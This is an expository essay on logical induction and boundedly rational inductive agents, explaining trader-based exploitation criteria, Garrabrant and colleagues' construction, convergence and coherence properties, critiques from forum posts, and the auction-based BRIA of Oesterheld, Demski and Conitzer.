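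In Garrabrant and colleagues' second example, no share ever pays out. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but prove neither sentence on its own. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in all.

| World | Value of the shares | Worth after the $5 cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | $20 | $15 |
| Only one true | $10 | $5 |
| Neither true | $0 | −$5 |

Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", no plausible world has both sentences false, so the trader is at least $5 ahead in every remaining world. If the reasoner kept those prices, the trader could repeat the purchase every day and exploit her.

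If shares paid out only on proof, the trader would never recover its $5, and her low prices would cost her nothing. Under that rule, a Dutch book argument works in only one direction. Suppose two sentences exclude each other and she prices a share in each at 30 cents. If she prices a share in "one or the other" at 50 cents, a bookmaker can sell her the two single shares, buy the combined one, and be sure of at least 10 cents. If she prices the combined share at 70 cents, he has to sell it and buy the single ones. He would then owe $1 and collect nothing if the combined sentence were proved but neither single sentence was. Valuing shares in worlds makes the argument work in both directions, because the combined share is worth exactly as much as the two single shares together in every plausible world.

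The definition is stricter than the finite-loss standard in one respect, since it counts gains that are only possible. Suppose the axioms neither prove nor refute φ, and the reasoner lets the price of φ fall toward zero. A trader can buy one share when the price is below 50 cents, another when it is below 25 cents, another when it is below 12.5 cents, and so on, and never spend more than $1 in total. The number of shares it holds grows without limit, and there is always a plausible world in which each share is worth $1. The trader therefore exploits the reasoner, even though L(T), the measure of sure losses, stays at zero and no proof will ever show that the reasoner lost a cent.

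The definition is more lenient toward losses that only a trader with unlimited credit could cause. Suppose the proof of the *n*th theorem in a list arrives on day 2ⁿ, and the reasoner prices that theorem at $1 − $1/*n* on day *n*. A trader buys one share of each theorem on its day. By day 1,024, the first ten proofs have arrived, and the trader has gained 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/10 dollars on those shares, or about $2.93. This gain grows without limit as more proofs arrive. But the trader also holds 1,014 shares that still await proof, which it bought for more than $1,000. If some plausible world makes all of those sentences false, the trader's holdings are worth less than −$1,000 in that world and their value is still falling, so the set of their plausible values has no lower bound and the trader does not exploit the reasoner.

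A cautious trader that holds only one unproved share at a time would buy theorems 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on. Its total gain would never reach $2, so it does not exploit her either. Yet she took a sure loss on every share she sold to the trader with endless credit. Her L(T) against that trader is 1 + ½ + … + 1/T, which meets the vanishing-average standard but fails the finite-loss standard. So "no unlimited losses" accurately summarizes the criterion only for opponents who never risk more than some fixed sum.

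### A separate bound for each trader

Even for those opponents, the order of the quantifiers matters. The criterion implies that

- for every efficiently computable trader with a lower bound on its plausible worth, there is a number B that its plausible worth never exceeds.

It does not imply that

- there is a number B that the plausible worth of no such trader ever exceeds.

The second claim is false of every logical inductor. The criterion tests each trader against a given spreadsheet of prices, which do not change when a new trader places an order. If one trader gains a dollar at those prices, another that places the same orders at a thousand times the size gains a thousand dollars.

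The larger trader also risks a thousand times as much, but even among traders that risk no more than a dollar, gains have no common bound against the reasoner that Garrabrant and colleagues construct. On the first day, that reasoner prices almost every sentence at 0, including infinitely many theorems. A trader with one of those theorems in its code can take a million shares for nothing and will be a million dollars ahead when the theorem is proved. Another trader can take a trillion shares, and each of them risks nothing and gains a finite amount.

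An owner who asks how much a system of this kind could lose therefore gets no answer until she says to whom.

### A sentence about its own price

No program can meet the zero-loss standard, because there is no decision procedure for logical truth. A more direct proof of this also shows why traders must act continuously. For any program that fills in the spreadsheet and any day *n*, a technique due to the logician Kurt Gödel lets us write a sentence χ that means "the price of χ on day *n* is below 50 cents".

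If the reasoner prices χ below 50 cents, χ is true and she should have priced it at $1. If she prices it at 50 cents or more, χ is false and she should have priced it at $0. In either case she is wrong by at least 50 cents, and anyone can prove whether χ is true or false by running her program and reading off the price. So no computable function gives probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every sentence that contradicts the axioms, because such a function would have to be right about χ.

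Suppose an opponent sees the exact price of the same sentence, buys a share if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. He is sure to gain at least 50 cents. If he does this with a new sentence of this kind every day, L(T) is at least T/2, so the reasoner fails the zero-loss standard and the weaker finite-loss and vanishing-average standards. He does not need unlimited credit, since he can wait for each proof before he bets again. No computable reasoner can put a limit on her losses to such an opponent.

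The continuity requirement excludes him, because his order jumps from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents. A continuous trader might buy one share at 49 cents, sell one at 51, and change its order steadily in between. At 50 cents it does nothing, so it cannot gain at that price. Other continuous traders can switch from buying to selling over a narrower range of prices, but each has some price at which it neither buys nor sells.

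Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for the *n*th such sentence, on day *n*, tends to 50 cents, or to 80 cents if the sentences mention 80 cents instead. They compare this to being asked by a friend with a precise brain scanner how likely you think it is that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80 per cent. If you grow sure that the claim is true, your confidence in it should fall, and if you grow sure it is false, your confidence should rise. You end up so close to 80 per cent that you cannot tell whether the scanner will show a probability below it.

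On one reading, continuity means that traders see prices with only limited precision. Most opponents of an AI system probably have this limitation, but a rival with an exact copy of the system's code does not. The practical danger seems small because a real system could refuse to bet on sentences about its own odds, whereas the theory assumes a reasoner who must accept every bet. Still, the guarantee depends on what opponents can observe as well as on how well the reasoner thinks.

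### Building a logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues prove by construction that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Each day, their inductor simulates a growing collection of traders and looks for prices at which they cannot profit as a group.

To list the traders, we pair every computer program with every polynomial time limit and number the pairs. On day *n*, we run the program in the *k*th pair for as many steps as its limit allows. If it produces a valid set of orders in that time, the *k*th trader places them. Otherwise, it trades nothing that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears on this list.

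**The construction caps each trader's budget.** For each trader and each whole number *b*, it makes a copy with a budget of *b* dollars. If the copy's orders could take its worth below −*b* in some plausible world, the construction scales them down until they cannot. A copy that has lost its whole budget in some plausible world stops trading. The cap doesn't affect a copy whose budget exceeds the original trader's losses in every plausible world, so if any trader exploits the reasoner, one of its capped copies does too.

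The construction then combines all the copies into one large trader, giving the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. Trader *k* joins on day *k*, so the program simulates only finitely many traders on any day. The combined trader can lose at most the sum of each budget times its weight, which is $2.

**Finding the prices.** Suppose that, after weighting, only two traders trade on a sentence today. At price *p*, an optimist orders 2 × (0.8 − *p*) shares and a pessimist orders 0.2 − *p*, where a negative number means selling. Their combined order is 1.8 − 3*p*, which is zero at a price of 60 cents. At that price the optimist buys 0.4 of a share, the pessimist sells 0.4, and the reasoner has no net position. The price is between the two traders' opinions, but closer to the optimist's, because the optimist orders twice as much for the same gap between price and opinion.

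With many sentences, an order for one may depend on the prices of all the others, so finding the prices is harder. One rule adjusts every price at once, raising it by the number of shares the combined trader would buy or lowering it by the number it would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. Because the orders are continuous, the rule is too, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, and neither trade can make money in any world.

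The exact prices might not be fractions that a computer can write down, so the program searches through fractions until it finds prices at which the combined trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day *n*, in any world. Its total gains therefore always stay below ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 dollar.

If the combined trader never gains $1, and the other copies together never lose more than $2, then the weighted gain of any single copy stays below $3. Dividing this bound by the copy's weight shows that the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* gains less than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars from the day it joins. Because this bound is finite, no efficiently computable trader exploits the reasoner.

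For trader 3 with a budget of $2, the limit is $96, while for trader 20 with a budget of $10, it is over $3 billion. These are upper bounds from the proof, and actual losses might be far smaller. The bounds depend on the numbering, which is arbitrary, so the designer's choice of which traders to list first affects which ones the reasoner is well protected against. The construction is also far too slow to be practical, and Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend anyone to use it. It shows that a machine could satisfy the criterion in principle.

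### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the criterion, usually by supposing that a property fails and describing a trader that would exploit the failure. The properties hold for every logical inductor, whatever algorithm produces it.

The simplest property is convergence, which means that the price of each sentence approaches a limit. Suppose the price of a sentence instead fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could repeatedly buy one share when the price was low and sell it when the price was high. This trader would make at least 20 cents each time, but its orders change abruptly at 40 and 60 cents, which breaks the continuity rule.

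A small change fixes this. The trader starts buying at 45 cents and smoothly increases its order as the price falls, until it owns a full share at 40. It starts selling at 55 cents and finishes by 60 as the price rises. It pays at most 45 cents a share and receives at least 55, so it still gains at least 10 cents in each cycle. The cycles never end, because the price keeps returning to both extremes.

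The trader must also limit its risk. If it bought 10 shares in one cycle, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after, it would profit every time, but its possible losses would be unbounded, so it would not count as exploiting the reasoner under the definition. It therefore never owns more than one share. Its worth then never drops below −45 cents in any world and rises without limit in all of them, so it exploits the reasoner. A logical inductor's prices therefore cannot swing this way, and the same argument applies to every other pair of prices.

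The limiting prices are consistent with each other. In the limit, every theorem has probability 1, every sentence that contradicts the axioms has probability 0, and if two sentences provably exclude each other, the probability of "one or the other" is the sum of their separate probabilities. The limiting prices therefore form a probability distribution over all the worlds that are consistent with the axioms. If they didn't, a trader could keep making sure profits. For example, if the price of a theorem settled at 97 cents, a trader could wait for its proof and for the price to come close to 97 cents, then buy one share a day at a sure profit of about 3 cents each. If the probabilities of two exclusive sentences did not add up in this way, a trader could buy the cheaper side and sell the more expensive one every day.

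Asymptotic coherence of this kind is not hard to achieve. A reasoner could price everything at $0 and raise each theorem to $1 when its proof arrives. Demski found a computable procedure with consistent limits in 2012. Garrabrant and colleagues think the main advantage of logical inductors is what they learn before the proofs arrive.

Suppose a program can quickly list the theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ..., but their proofs appear only after 1, 10, 100, ... days. As *n* grows, a logical inductor's price for φₙ on day *n* still tends to $1, long before the proof appears. If the price were below 90 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share at that price, wait for the proof, collect at least 10 cents of profit, and then buy a share of another underpriced theorem. The trader would gain without limit and never have more than 90 cents at risk.

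For instance, the theorems might be that a certain slow program prints 0, 1 or 2 when given the input 1, the input 2, and so on. Even if there is no general proof that it always does, the reasoner learns the pattern and comes to expect one of those three outputs long before anyone could finish running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the next ones.

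When there is no pattern to find, the reasoner learns the frequencies. For example, if no efficient method predicts certain very late digits of π, she comes to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to each one being a 7, until she can calculate that digit.

The theory of logical induction covers beliefs but not yet preferences, because a logical inductor does not choose actions, or even which question to work on next.

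It also puts no bound on how long the reasoner takes to notice a pattern, since a price that "tends to $1" may take arbitrarily long to get close, and she may hold inconsistent prices in the meantime. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. Such a program could be used to test whether any sentence is a theorem, by searching for a proof while checking whether the price is ever outside a margin after the day computed for it. The search would eventually find a proof of any theorem, and the price of any other sentence settles below $1, so it would eventually fail one of these checks. No such test exists, so the program can't exist either.

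## The incoherence that a logical inductor may keep

A logical inductor can be badly inconsistent before its prices settle. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a reasoner who needs more than 17 days to learn how "and" works for two sentences, φ and ψ. On day 17 she might price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ alone at 1 cent, although "φ and ψ" cannot be true unless ψ is. If she then calculated the probability of φ given ψ as 0.12/0.01, she would get 1,200 per cent.

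### Any finite number of bad days

Garrabrant and colleagues state this leniency most generally in a theorem they call closure under finite perturbations. If two spreadsheets of prices differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. For example, we can set every price in a logical inductor to 0 on day 23 and still have a logical inductor.

The reason is easiest to see when each day's prices fit in a finite table. Suppose some trader exploited the spreadsheet with the ruined day. A second trader could place the same orders against the original spreadsheet on every day except day 23, when it does nothing. Some later orders may depend on day 23's prices, so the second trader's code includes a copy of the ruined ones. The two traders' holdings then differ only by the first trader's order on day 23, whose value is bounded. So if the first trader exploits the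 ruined spreadsheet, the second exploits the original. But the original is a logical inductor, which no trader can exploit, so no trader can exploit the ruined spreadsheet either. The same argument works for a million ruined days.

The criterion alone therefore does not constrain behaviour over any finite period. Someone could fill in the first thousand years of the spreadsheet at random, continue with the prices of a logical inductor, and the result would still be a logical inductor. A forecast that advanced AI will satisfy the criterion is compatible with any inconsistency that people have measured in language models or will measure in later systems over the next century. To predict what a system will do by some date, one would need to know its program or have evidence about how fast similar systems improve.

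A reasoner who changed her mind only by Bayes' rule could not recover from a day like the 23rd. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a probability of 0 stays at 0 whatever she observes. For this reason the statistician Dennis Lindley recommended Cromwell's rule, his name for reserving probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and logical truths. A logical inductor may break this rule. It might assign probability 1 for a while to the claim that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four, and it can still lower that probability later because its prices don't have to be derived from the previous day's prices.

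### Right about each sentence, wrong about some sentence every day

Lasting inconsistency must involve infinitely many days. For each sentence φ, the price Pₙ(φ) on day *n* approaches a limit P∞(φ), but this can mean two things.

- **Convergence sentence by sentence:** for every sentence φ and every margin ε > 0, there is a day N after which Pₙ(φ) stays within ε of P∞(φ).
- **Convergence everywhere at once:** for every margin ε > 0, there is a day N after which Pₙ(φ) stays within ε of P∞(φ) for every sentence φ.

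The first allows a different N for each sentence, while the second needs one N that works for all of them. Suppose a reasoner has an endless list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and on day *n* she prices the first *n* at $1 and the rest at $0. Her errors are as follows.

| | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₃ | φ₄ | φ₅ | Largest error on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Day 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
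| Day 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Day 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

She is eventually right about each theorem, because every column ends in zeros, but on any given day she is completely wrong about infinitely many theorems, because every row contains infinitely many ones.

Logical inductors converge only in the first sense. On day *n*, the price of the sentence "the price of this sentence on day *n* is below 50 cents" is always at least 50 cents from its true value, and it approaches that value only later. There is one such sentence for each day, so on every day some price is at least 50 cents from its limit.

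The reasoner that Garrabrant and colleagues construct has larger gaps. Each day it prices all but finitely many sentences at 0, so for infinitely many sentences φ it prices both φ and "not φ" at 0. A bookmaker could take one share of each for nothing, and together they would be worth $1 in every world. The reasoner is therefore open to a $1 Dutch book every day, forever, yet no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

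### What a trader can find in time

The traders fail because they cannot identify the right sentences soon enough. With the list in the table, a trader could succeed if a fast program can write out each theorem by the day before the reasoner corrects its price. On day *n*, the trader buys one share of φₙ₊₁ for $0, and the next day it sells the share for $1. After 101 days it has made $100 without risking anything or waiting for a proof. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep pricing theorems at $0 until the day it corrects them if a fast program can list them in time.

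She also couldn't escape by moving through the list a little faster. If one program can quickly list φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, another can quickly list φ₁, φ₄, φ₉ and so on, so the price of theorem *n*² on day *n* must also tend to $1. The same holds for *n*³ or any other polynomial. Once she has learned this pattern, she prices the millionth theorem well by day 1,000.

No trader can exploit the constructed reasoner, because she may take as long as she needs to fill in each column, while every trader has a polynomial time limit. A trader that found a pair priced at 0 on infinitely many days would make a dollar each time at no risk. So each trader can find such pairs on only finitely many days, even though infinitely many exist every day.

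A logical inductor cannot keep making errors of a fixed size where a trader can find them, however rare they are. Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $1 once its proof has appeared, except on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, when her price falls to 50 cents. She makes at most nine such mistakes in the first billion days, and they cost her no more than $4.50 against a trader that buys one share each time. Her average loss per day tends to zero, so she meets the vanishing-average standard. But the trader exploits her, because its gains grow without limit and it risks nothing. It needs no list of the days, because its order can depend on the price, rising smoothly from nothing at $1 to a full share at 50 cents.

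The same holds before the proof appears, since a trader can hold one share at a time and wait, as before.

When errors shrink, the trader's risk matters more. Suppose that after the proof of "1 + 1 = 2" appears, the reasoner prices the sentence at $1 − $1/*n* on day *n*. A trader can buy *n* shares each day and gain $1 each time without risk, since each share is already worth $1 in every plausible world. It could even buy 2ⁿ shares, because a program can write that number in about *n* binary digits. So from some day on, the error for any sentence whose proof has appeared must be smaller than 1/2ⁿ dollars. On day 30 that bound is about a ten-millionth of a cent, though it may not apply until much later.

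Such large orders are too risky while a proof is outstanding. The reasoner in the earlier example, who priced the *n*th theorem at $1 − $1/*n* on day *n*, was safe from the cautious trader because the late proofs tied up the trader's money.

But this protection disappears if she corrects herself quickly. Suppose she makes the same mistake on day *n* and raises the price of that theorem to $1 on day *n* + 1. A trader can sell each share after a day and use the money to buy the next one. Its total profit, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … dollars, grows without limit, and it never needs to hold more than one share overnight. So correcting each mistake promptly can disqualify her where correcting it slowly might not, because the trader gets its money back sooner.

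| Lasting pattern of error | Compatible with the criterion? |
|---|---|
| Any errors at all, on finitely many days | Yes |
| A sentence and its negation both at $0, where no efficient trader can keep finding them | Yes |
| 50 cents on a proved theorem, on days 10, 100, 1,000, … | No |
| $1 on the next theorem in an easily listed sequence, every day | No |
| 1/*n* dollars on a proved theorem, every day *n* | No |
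| 1/*n* dollars on the *n*th theorem in an easily listed sequence on day *n*, corrected the next day | No |
| The same, corrected only when the proof appears on day 2ⁿ | The cautious trader described earlier does not rule it out |

### Errors that no trader can turn into money

To profit from a mispriced sentence, a trader must be able to find it and tell whether its price is too high or too low. The sentences about their own prices are easy to list, but a continuous trader cannot keep profiting from them as their prices approach 50 cents. Similarly, a price of 10 cents for "this digit is a 7", said of a late digit of π, is always wrong by 10 or 90 cents, but a trader who cannot predict the digit does not know whether to buy or sell.

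Traders can still make related prices fit together. Suppose there are seven lists of sentences, each easy to write out, and exactly three of the seven sentences in each position are true, but it is hard to tell which three. The sum of the seven prices for position *n* on day *n* tends to $3 as *n* grows, even though individual prices may still be far from the truth and may move up and down as the reasoner learns more.

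A logical inductor can also have a very poor record over long periods without being inconsistent. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a cluster are all true if a certain digit very far into π is even, and all false if it is odd. If no efficient method predicts these digits, the inductor's price for each new sentence tends to 50 cents, which is a sensible price.

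However, the latest complete cluster always contains slightly over 90 per cent of the sentences so far. After four clusters, for example, it contains 1,000 of the 1,111. The share of true sentences rises above 90 per cent after a true cluster and falls below 10 per cent after a false one. An observer could find that nearly all of the billion sentences she had priced at about 50 cents were true. Later, when she had priced many more at about 50 cents, the observer might find that nearly all of them were false.

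The criterion's guarantee about her average error depends on how soon she can learn from the results. If a fast program can work out how each earlier prediction turned out before the next one is due, her average error tends to zero. Otherwise it only has to return close to zero repeatedly, and it may be large on most days in between. When results arrive in large groups that share a cause, an auditor who judged an AI system's consistency by its record of correct predictions could therefore fail a system that has nothing to correct.

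### How long the corrections take

Garrabrant and colleagues say that a reasoner learns a list of sentences "in a timely manner" when her price for the *n*th sentence on day *n* tends to the right value as *n* grows. The phrase can mislead, because she may first misprice every sentence on the list for an arbitrarily long time.

Their construction limits how often any one trader can profit. Suppose the copy of trader 3 whose gains stay below $96 buys one share of an underpriced theorem, waits for the proof, gains at least 10 cents, and then buys another. It can complete fewer than 960 such bets, but the construction doesn't limit how long they take.

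Suppose the proof of the *n*th theorem arrives on day 10ⁿ⁻¹. The trader buys theorem 2 on day 2 and collects on day 10. It then buys theorem 10, which pays out on day 1,000,000,000. The theorem it buys on that day pays out on a day whose number has a billion digits. By then it has completed three bets, and the reasoner could have underpriced every other theorem on the list without losing anything more to this trader. Garrabrant and colleagues chose their traders to make the proofs easy, and they point out that a cleverer trader could exploit such mistakes faster. But their theorems do not give a date by which the mistakes must stop.

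Garrabrant and colleagues also leave open how long their algorithm takes to run, because this depends heavily on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions. They expect a trade-off for logical inductors in general, where a reasoner who computes for longer each day can approach her final prices in fewer days. Measuring this trade-off was an open problem in 2016. A designer could save computing time by protecting the reasoner only against traders that need at most about *n*² steps on day *n*, but the reasoner would then learn fewer patterns. They suggest that a version with very simple traders and approximate prices might work well in some narrow field, but leave this to be tested.

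The trade-off still appears to be open. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents the criterion in its original form. It also discusses programs that cooperate with an opponent if they can prove within a set budget that the opponent will cooperate too. Such a program learns only whether it found a proof in time. A logical inductor could instead give a probability to "my opponent will cooperate" while the search continues. The speed of learning matters a great deal here, because an agent that must choose today gains little from a guarantee about its eventual probabilities.

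### Is the criterion well chosen?

The forum post *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* argues that an efficient trader could exploit a reasoner who used her limiting prices from the start. This is surprising because those prices are perfectly consistent, so she would never face a sure loss and would meet the zero-loss standard. Even without this argument, the formal definition of a logical inductor excludes these prices, because no computer program can produce them.

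The post uses a branching set of sentences that the axioms leave undecided, which we can think of as claims about an endless series of coin tosses. There are two claims about the first toss, four about the first two tosses, and 2ᵐ about the first *m* tosses. Exactly one claim in each group is true, so the prices in each group must add up to $1, since otherwise a trader could make the same sure profit every day. At least one claim in the *m*th group therefore costs no more than 1/2ᵐ dollars.

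The trader goes through all the claims in order. Each day it sells the shares it bought the day before and spends $1 on the next claim. Since prices never change, it gets its dollar back each time and never risks more than $1. When it reaches a claim that costs 1/2²⁰ dollars or less, its dollar buys over a million shares, and in some plausible world each of them is worth $1. Later groups offer even larger possible gains, so the trader's highest plausible worth has no limit. The trader therefore exploits the reasoner, by definition.

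Yet this trader never makes any money. It buys for $1 and sells for $1 forever, and it is enormously wealthy only in some possible worlds, on days when it holds the right shares. The logical induction criterion therefore bans sure profits and also requires that no possibility be priced too low. The argument about AI needs only the ban on sure profits, because developers and rivals select systems by the losses those systems actually suffer. So not every failure of the criterion is a weakness that competition would remove.

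*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* proposes two weaker definitions of exploitation. One would count a trader's gains only if the worlds in which they grow without limit have a positive probability when taken together. In the example, the price falls by at least half with each toss along the lowest-priced branch, so the world that follows this branch for ever has probability zero. A logical inductor's limiting prices stay above some positive amount for any consistent list of claims that a program can produce, so no program could list the claims that are true in this world.

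The other proposal would require the trader's worth in some world to tend to infinity, whereas the present definition requires only that its peaks grow without bound. In the world just described, the trader's worth does not tend to infinity, because it is down $1 on most days and rich on only a few. However, a reply to the post sketches a different trader that defeats constant prices even under the stricter definition. It looks for an endless series of sentences such that the claim "the first *n* are all true" costs at most 1/2ⁿ dollars. It buys and keeps a share in each of these claims, spending at most $1 in total. In a world where every sentence in the series is true, the trader's worth rises by a dollar with each purchase and never falls back.

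The choice between definitions may matter less than it seems. A relaxed criterion would allow constant prices, but someone can use them successfully only if she already knows what the deductive process will prove. In a later forum discussion, a contributor recalled an unpublished proof that any single method that meets this relaxed criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one. If this is right, relaxing the criterion admits reasoners who happen to know the answers in advance, but no new general method of learning them.

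A mixture of two reasoners' prices can also fail the criterion even when both reasoners satisfy it. The post *the set of logical inductors is not convex* gives an example that uses, for each day *n*, the sentence "the first reasoner's price for this sentence on day *n* is below 50 cents". The first reasoner's prices for these sentences tend to 50 cents. The second reasoner faces a larger class of traders, who have enough time to run the first reasoner's program, so her prices tend to $1 for the true sentences and $0 for the false ones.

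Averaging the two gives a price close to 75 cents when the sentence is true and 25 cents when it is false. A trader without time to run either program can now learn the answer from the price. It buys near 75 cents, sells near 25, and changes its order smoothly in between, so it gains about 25 cents on each bet. By waiting for each result before betting again, it keeps its risk small while its gains grow without limit. A company that averages the forecasts of several AI systems therefore cannot assume that the average is as hard to exploit as each system alone.

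## Boundedly rational inductive agents: choices with vanishing average loss

The simplest way to get choices from a logical inductor is to estimate the value of each option with it and take the option with the highest estimate. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows that an agent that does this can choose $5 over $10 every day forever, even though it wants as much money as possible. The agent uses the prices of conditional bets to estimate the value of taking the $10, and these bets are refunded if it takes the $5. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that the agent would get nothing if it took the $10. At the resulting prices the agent takes the $5, so the trader gets its stake back and can make the same bet the next day.

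The agent's beliefs satisfy the logical induction criterion, but it gives up $5 a day. If L(T) includes what an agent gives up by taking an option certain to pay less than another on offer, then L(T) = 5T dollars, which fails all three standards. One remedy is for the agent to take each option at random with some small probability, so that it sees what the $10 is worth. If that probability is 1 per cent, it still takes the $5 about once every hundred days, and L(T) grows by about 5 cents a day. Garrabrant adds that taking a bad option at random could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions.

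*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines an agent that never stops testing its options but can test bad ones less and less often. The paper calls it a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA.

### Promises and tests

In each round, the agent chooses an option from a finite list, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define the rewards the other options would have given. A hypothesis specifies a recommended option and a promised reward for each round, and the agent tests the hypothesis by taking that option. The designer decides which hypotheses the agent has to consider, such as all those computable within some time limit.

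Let *e*ₜ be the agent's estimate in round *t*, *r*ₜ its reward, and *h*ₜ the reward that a hypothesis promises. A BRIA meets two conditions.

- **No overestimation.** For every margin ε > 0, there is a round after which the average of *e*ₜ − *r*ₜ over all rounds so far stays below ε.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have good reason to reject it. The record of the hypothesis, which is the sum of *r*ₜ − *h*ₜ over the rounds that tested it, must tend to minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

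To see how the conditions work together, suppose that in each round the agent can take a guaranteed payment *x* or a bet that pays the value of a very late binary digit of π (0 or 1). If the agent cannot predict these digits, the bet is worth about ½. The ban on overestimation does not constrain the agent's choices, since the agent could always take the bet and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1.

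The agent also considers the hypothesis "take the sure payment, it pays *x*". This promise always holds, so the hypothesis's record never falls, and the agent may estimate less than *x* in only finitely many rounds. The hypothesis "take the bet, it pays 0.49" gains about 0.01 per test on average, so the agent's estimate must also eventually stay at or above 0.49. The same holds for every other number below ½. In the limit, the agent must therefore estimate at least the larger of *x* and ½, and because it must not overestimate on average, it must also earn that much. It can do this only by taking the bet when *x* is below ½ and the sure payment when *x* is above ½, with exceptions that become rare.

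Oesterheld and colleagues show that the simpler method of following whichever hypothesis has earned the most in tests fails. In a simplified version of their example, the agent chooses between sure payments of 0.2 and 0.4 in odd rounds, and of 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds. If it tests "take the larger" only in odd rounds and "take the smaller" only in even rounds, the worse rule, "take the smaller", earns 0.6 per test and "take the larger" earns 0.4. Promises correct for this because a hypothesis that recommends the larger payment and promises that amount is accurate in every round, whichever rounds the agent picks for its tests.

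### An auction for the right to decide

Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has an account that starts at zero, and each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its whole balance, whichever is less. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner then pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that overpromises loses money when it wins, so it soon cannot bid high, while one whose promises are accurate breaks even.

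Each hypothesis also needs an income, since otherwise it could never make a first bid above zero or bid again after unlucky losses. In round *n*, hypothesis *i* receives an allowance of 1/(*n* × *i*²). The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so every hypothesis can eventually afford another test.

The allowances also limit how much the agent can overestimate. No account ever falls below zero, so the winners together cannot have lost more than the total of all allowances. Their losses are the differences between their bids and the rewards, which add up to the agent's total overestimation. By round T, this total is therefore at most

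(1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/T) × (1 + ¼ + ¹⁄₉ + …).

The sum in the second bracket is π²/6, or about 1.645. By round one million, the sum in the first bracket is about 14.39, so the bound is about 24 in total, or about 0.00002 per round.

| Round T | Bound on total overestimation | Bound per round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.5 | 0.085 |
| 10,000 | 16.1 | 0.0016 |
| 1,000,000 | 23.7 | 0.000024 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 35.0 | 0.000000035 |

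The bound on average loss tends to zero, but the bound on total loss keeps growing. A designer could try to cap the total loss from testing hypotheses by using smaller allowances of 1/(*n*² × *i*²), which add up to about 2.7 over all rounds and hypotheses, but in this auction that can lead to a much larger loss. Suppose option A always pays ½ and option B always pays 1. Hypothesis 1 is "take A, it pays ½" and hypothesis 2 is "take B, it pays 1". Once hypothesis 1 has won the opening round, it can bid ½ in every later round. Hypothesis 2 receives about 0.41 in total, and later hypotheses receive even less, so none of them can outbid hypothesis 1. The agent therefore takes A forever and gets ½ less than it could in every round.

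A BRIA also needs more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. Otherwise, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the factor by which the agent's computing time exceeds that of the hypotheses can grow as slowly as the designer likes. The auction therefore needs much less computation than constructing a logical inductor. They leave open whether the theory can improve real systems.

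### Money extraction and lotteries

The auction is one way to build a BRIA, but the main theorems hold for every BRIA. Suppose that in each round some option guarantees a reward of at least *g*, which may change from round to round, and that a fast program can find this option and compute *g*. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the agent's average reward is at least the average of *g*. The proof considers the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises *g*. Its record never falls below zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely often and must estimate at least *g* from then on. Since the agent is not allowed to overestimate on average, it must also earn that much.

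The theorem solves the problem of the $5 and the $10, because "take the $10, it pays $10" is always accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues also interpret it as showing immunity to money extraction. If a dealer offers a customer a cycle of trades that would lose her money, she can always refuse and keep what she has. A BRIA in her place might still pay the dealer from time to time, but its average loss per round would tend to zero.

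This immunity covers one decision at a time, since a BRIA learns to take whatever pays most in the current round, regardless of what happens later. Suppose a dealer offers a choice between 0.5 and 0.6, and whenever the agent takes the 0.6, every option in the next round pays nothing. A BRIA learns to take the 0.6 nearly every time and averages 0.3 per round, which is 0.2 less than it would get by always taking the 0.5. This loss doesn't violate either condition. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that a different kind of auction, in which hypotheses bid on combinations of decisions, could let the agent plan across rounds.

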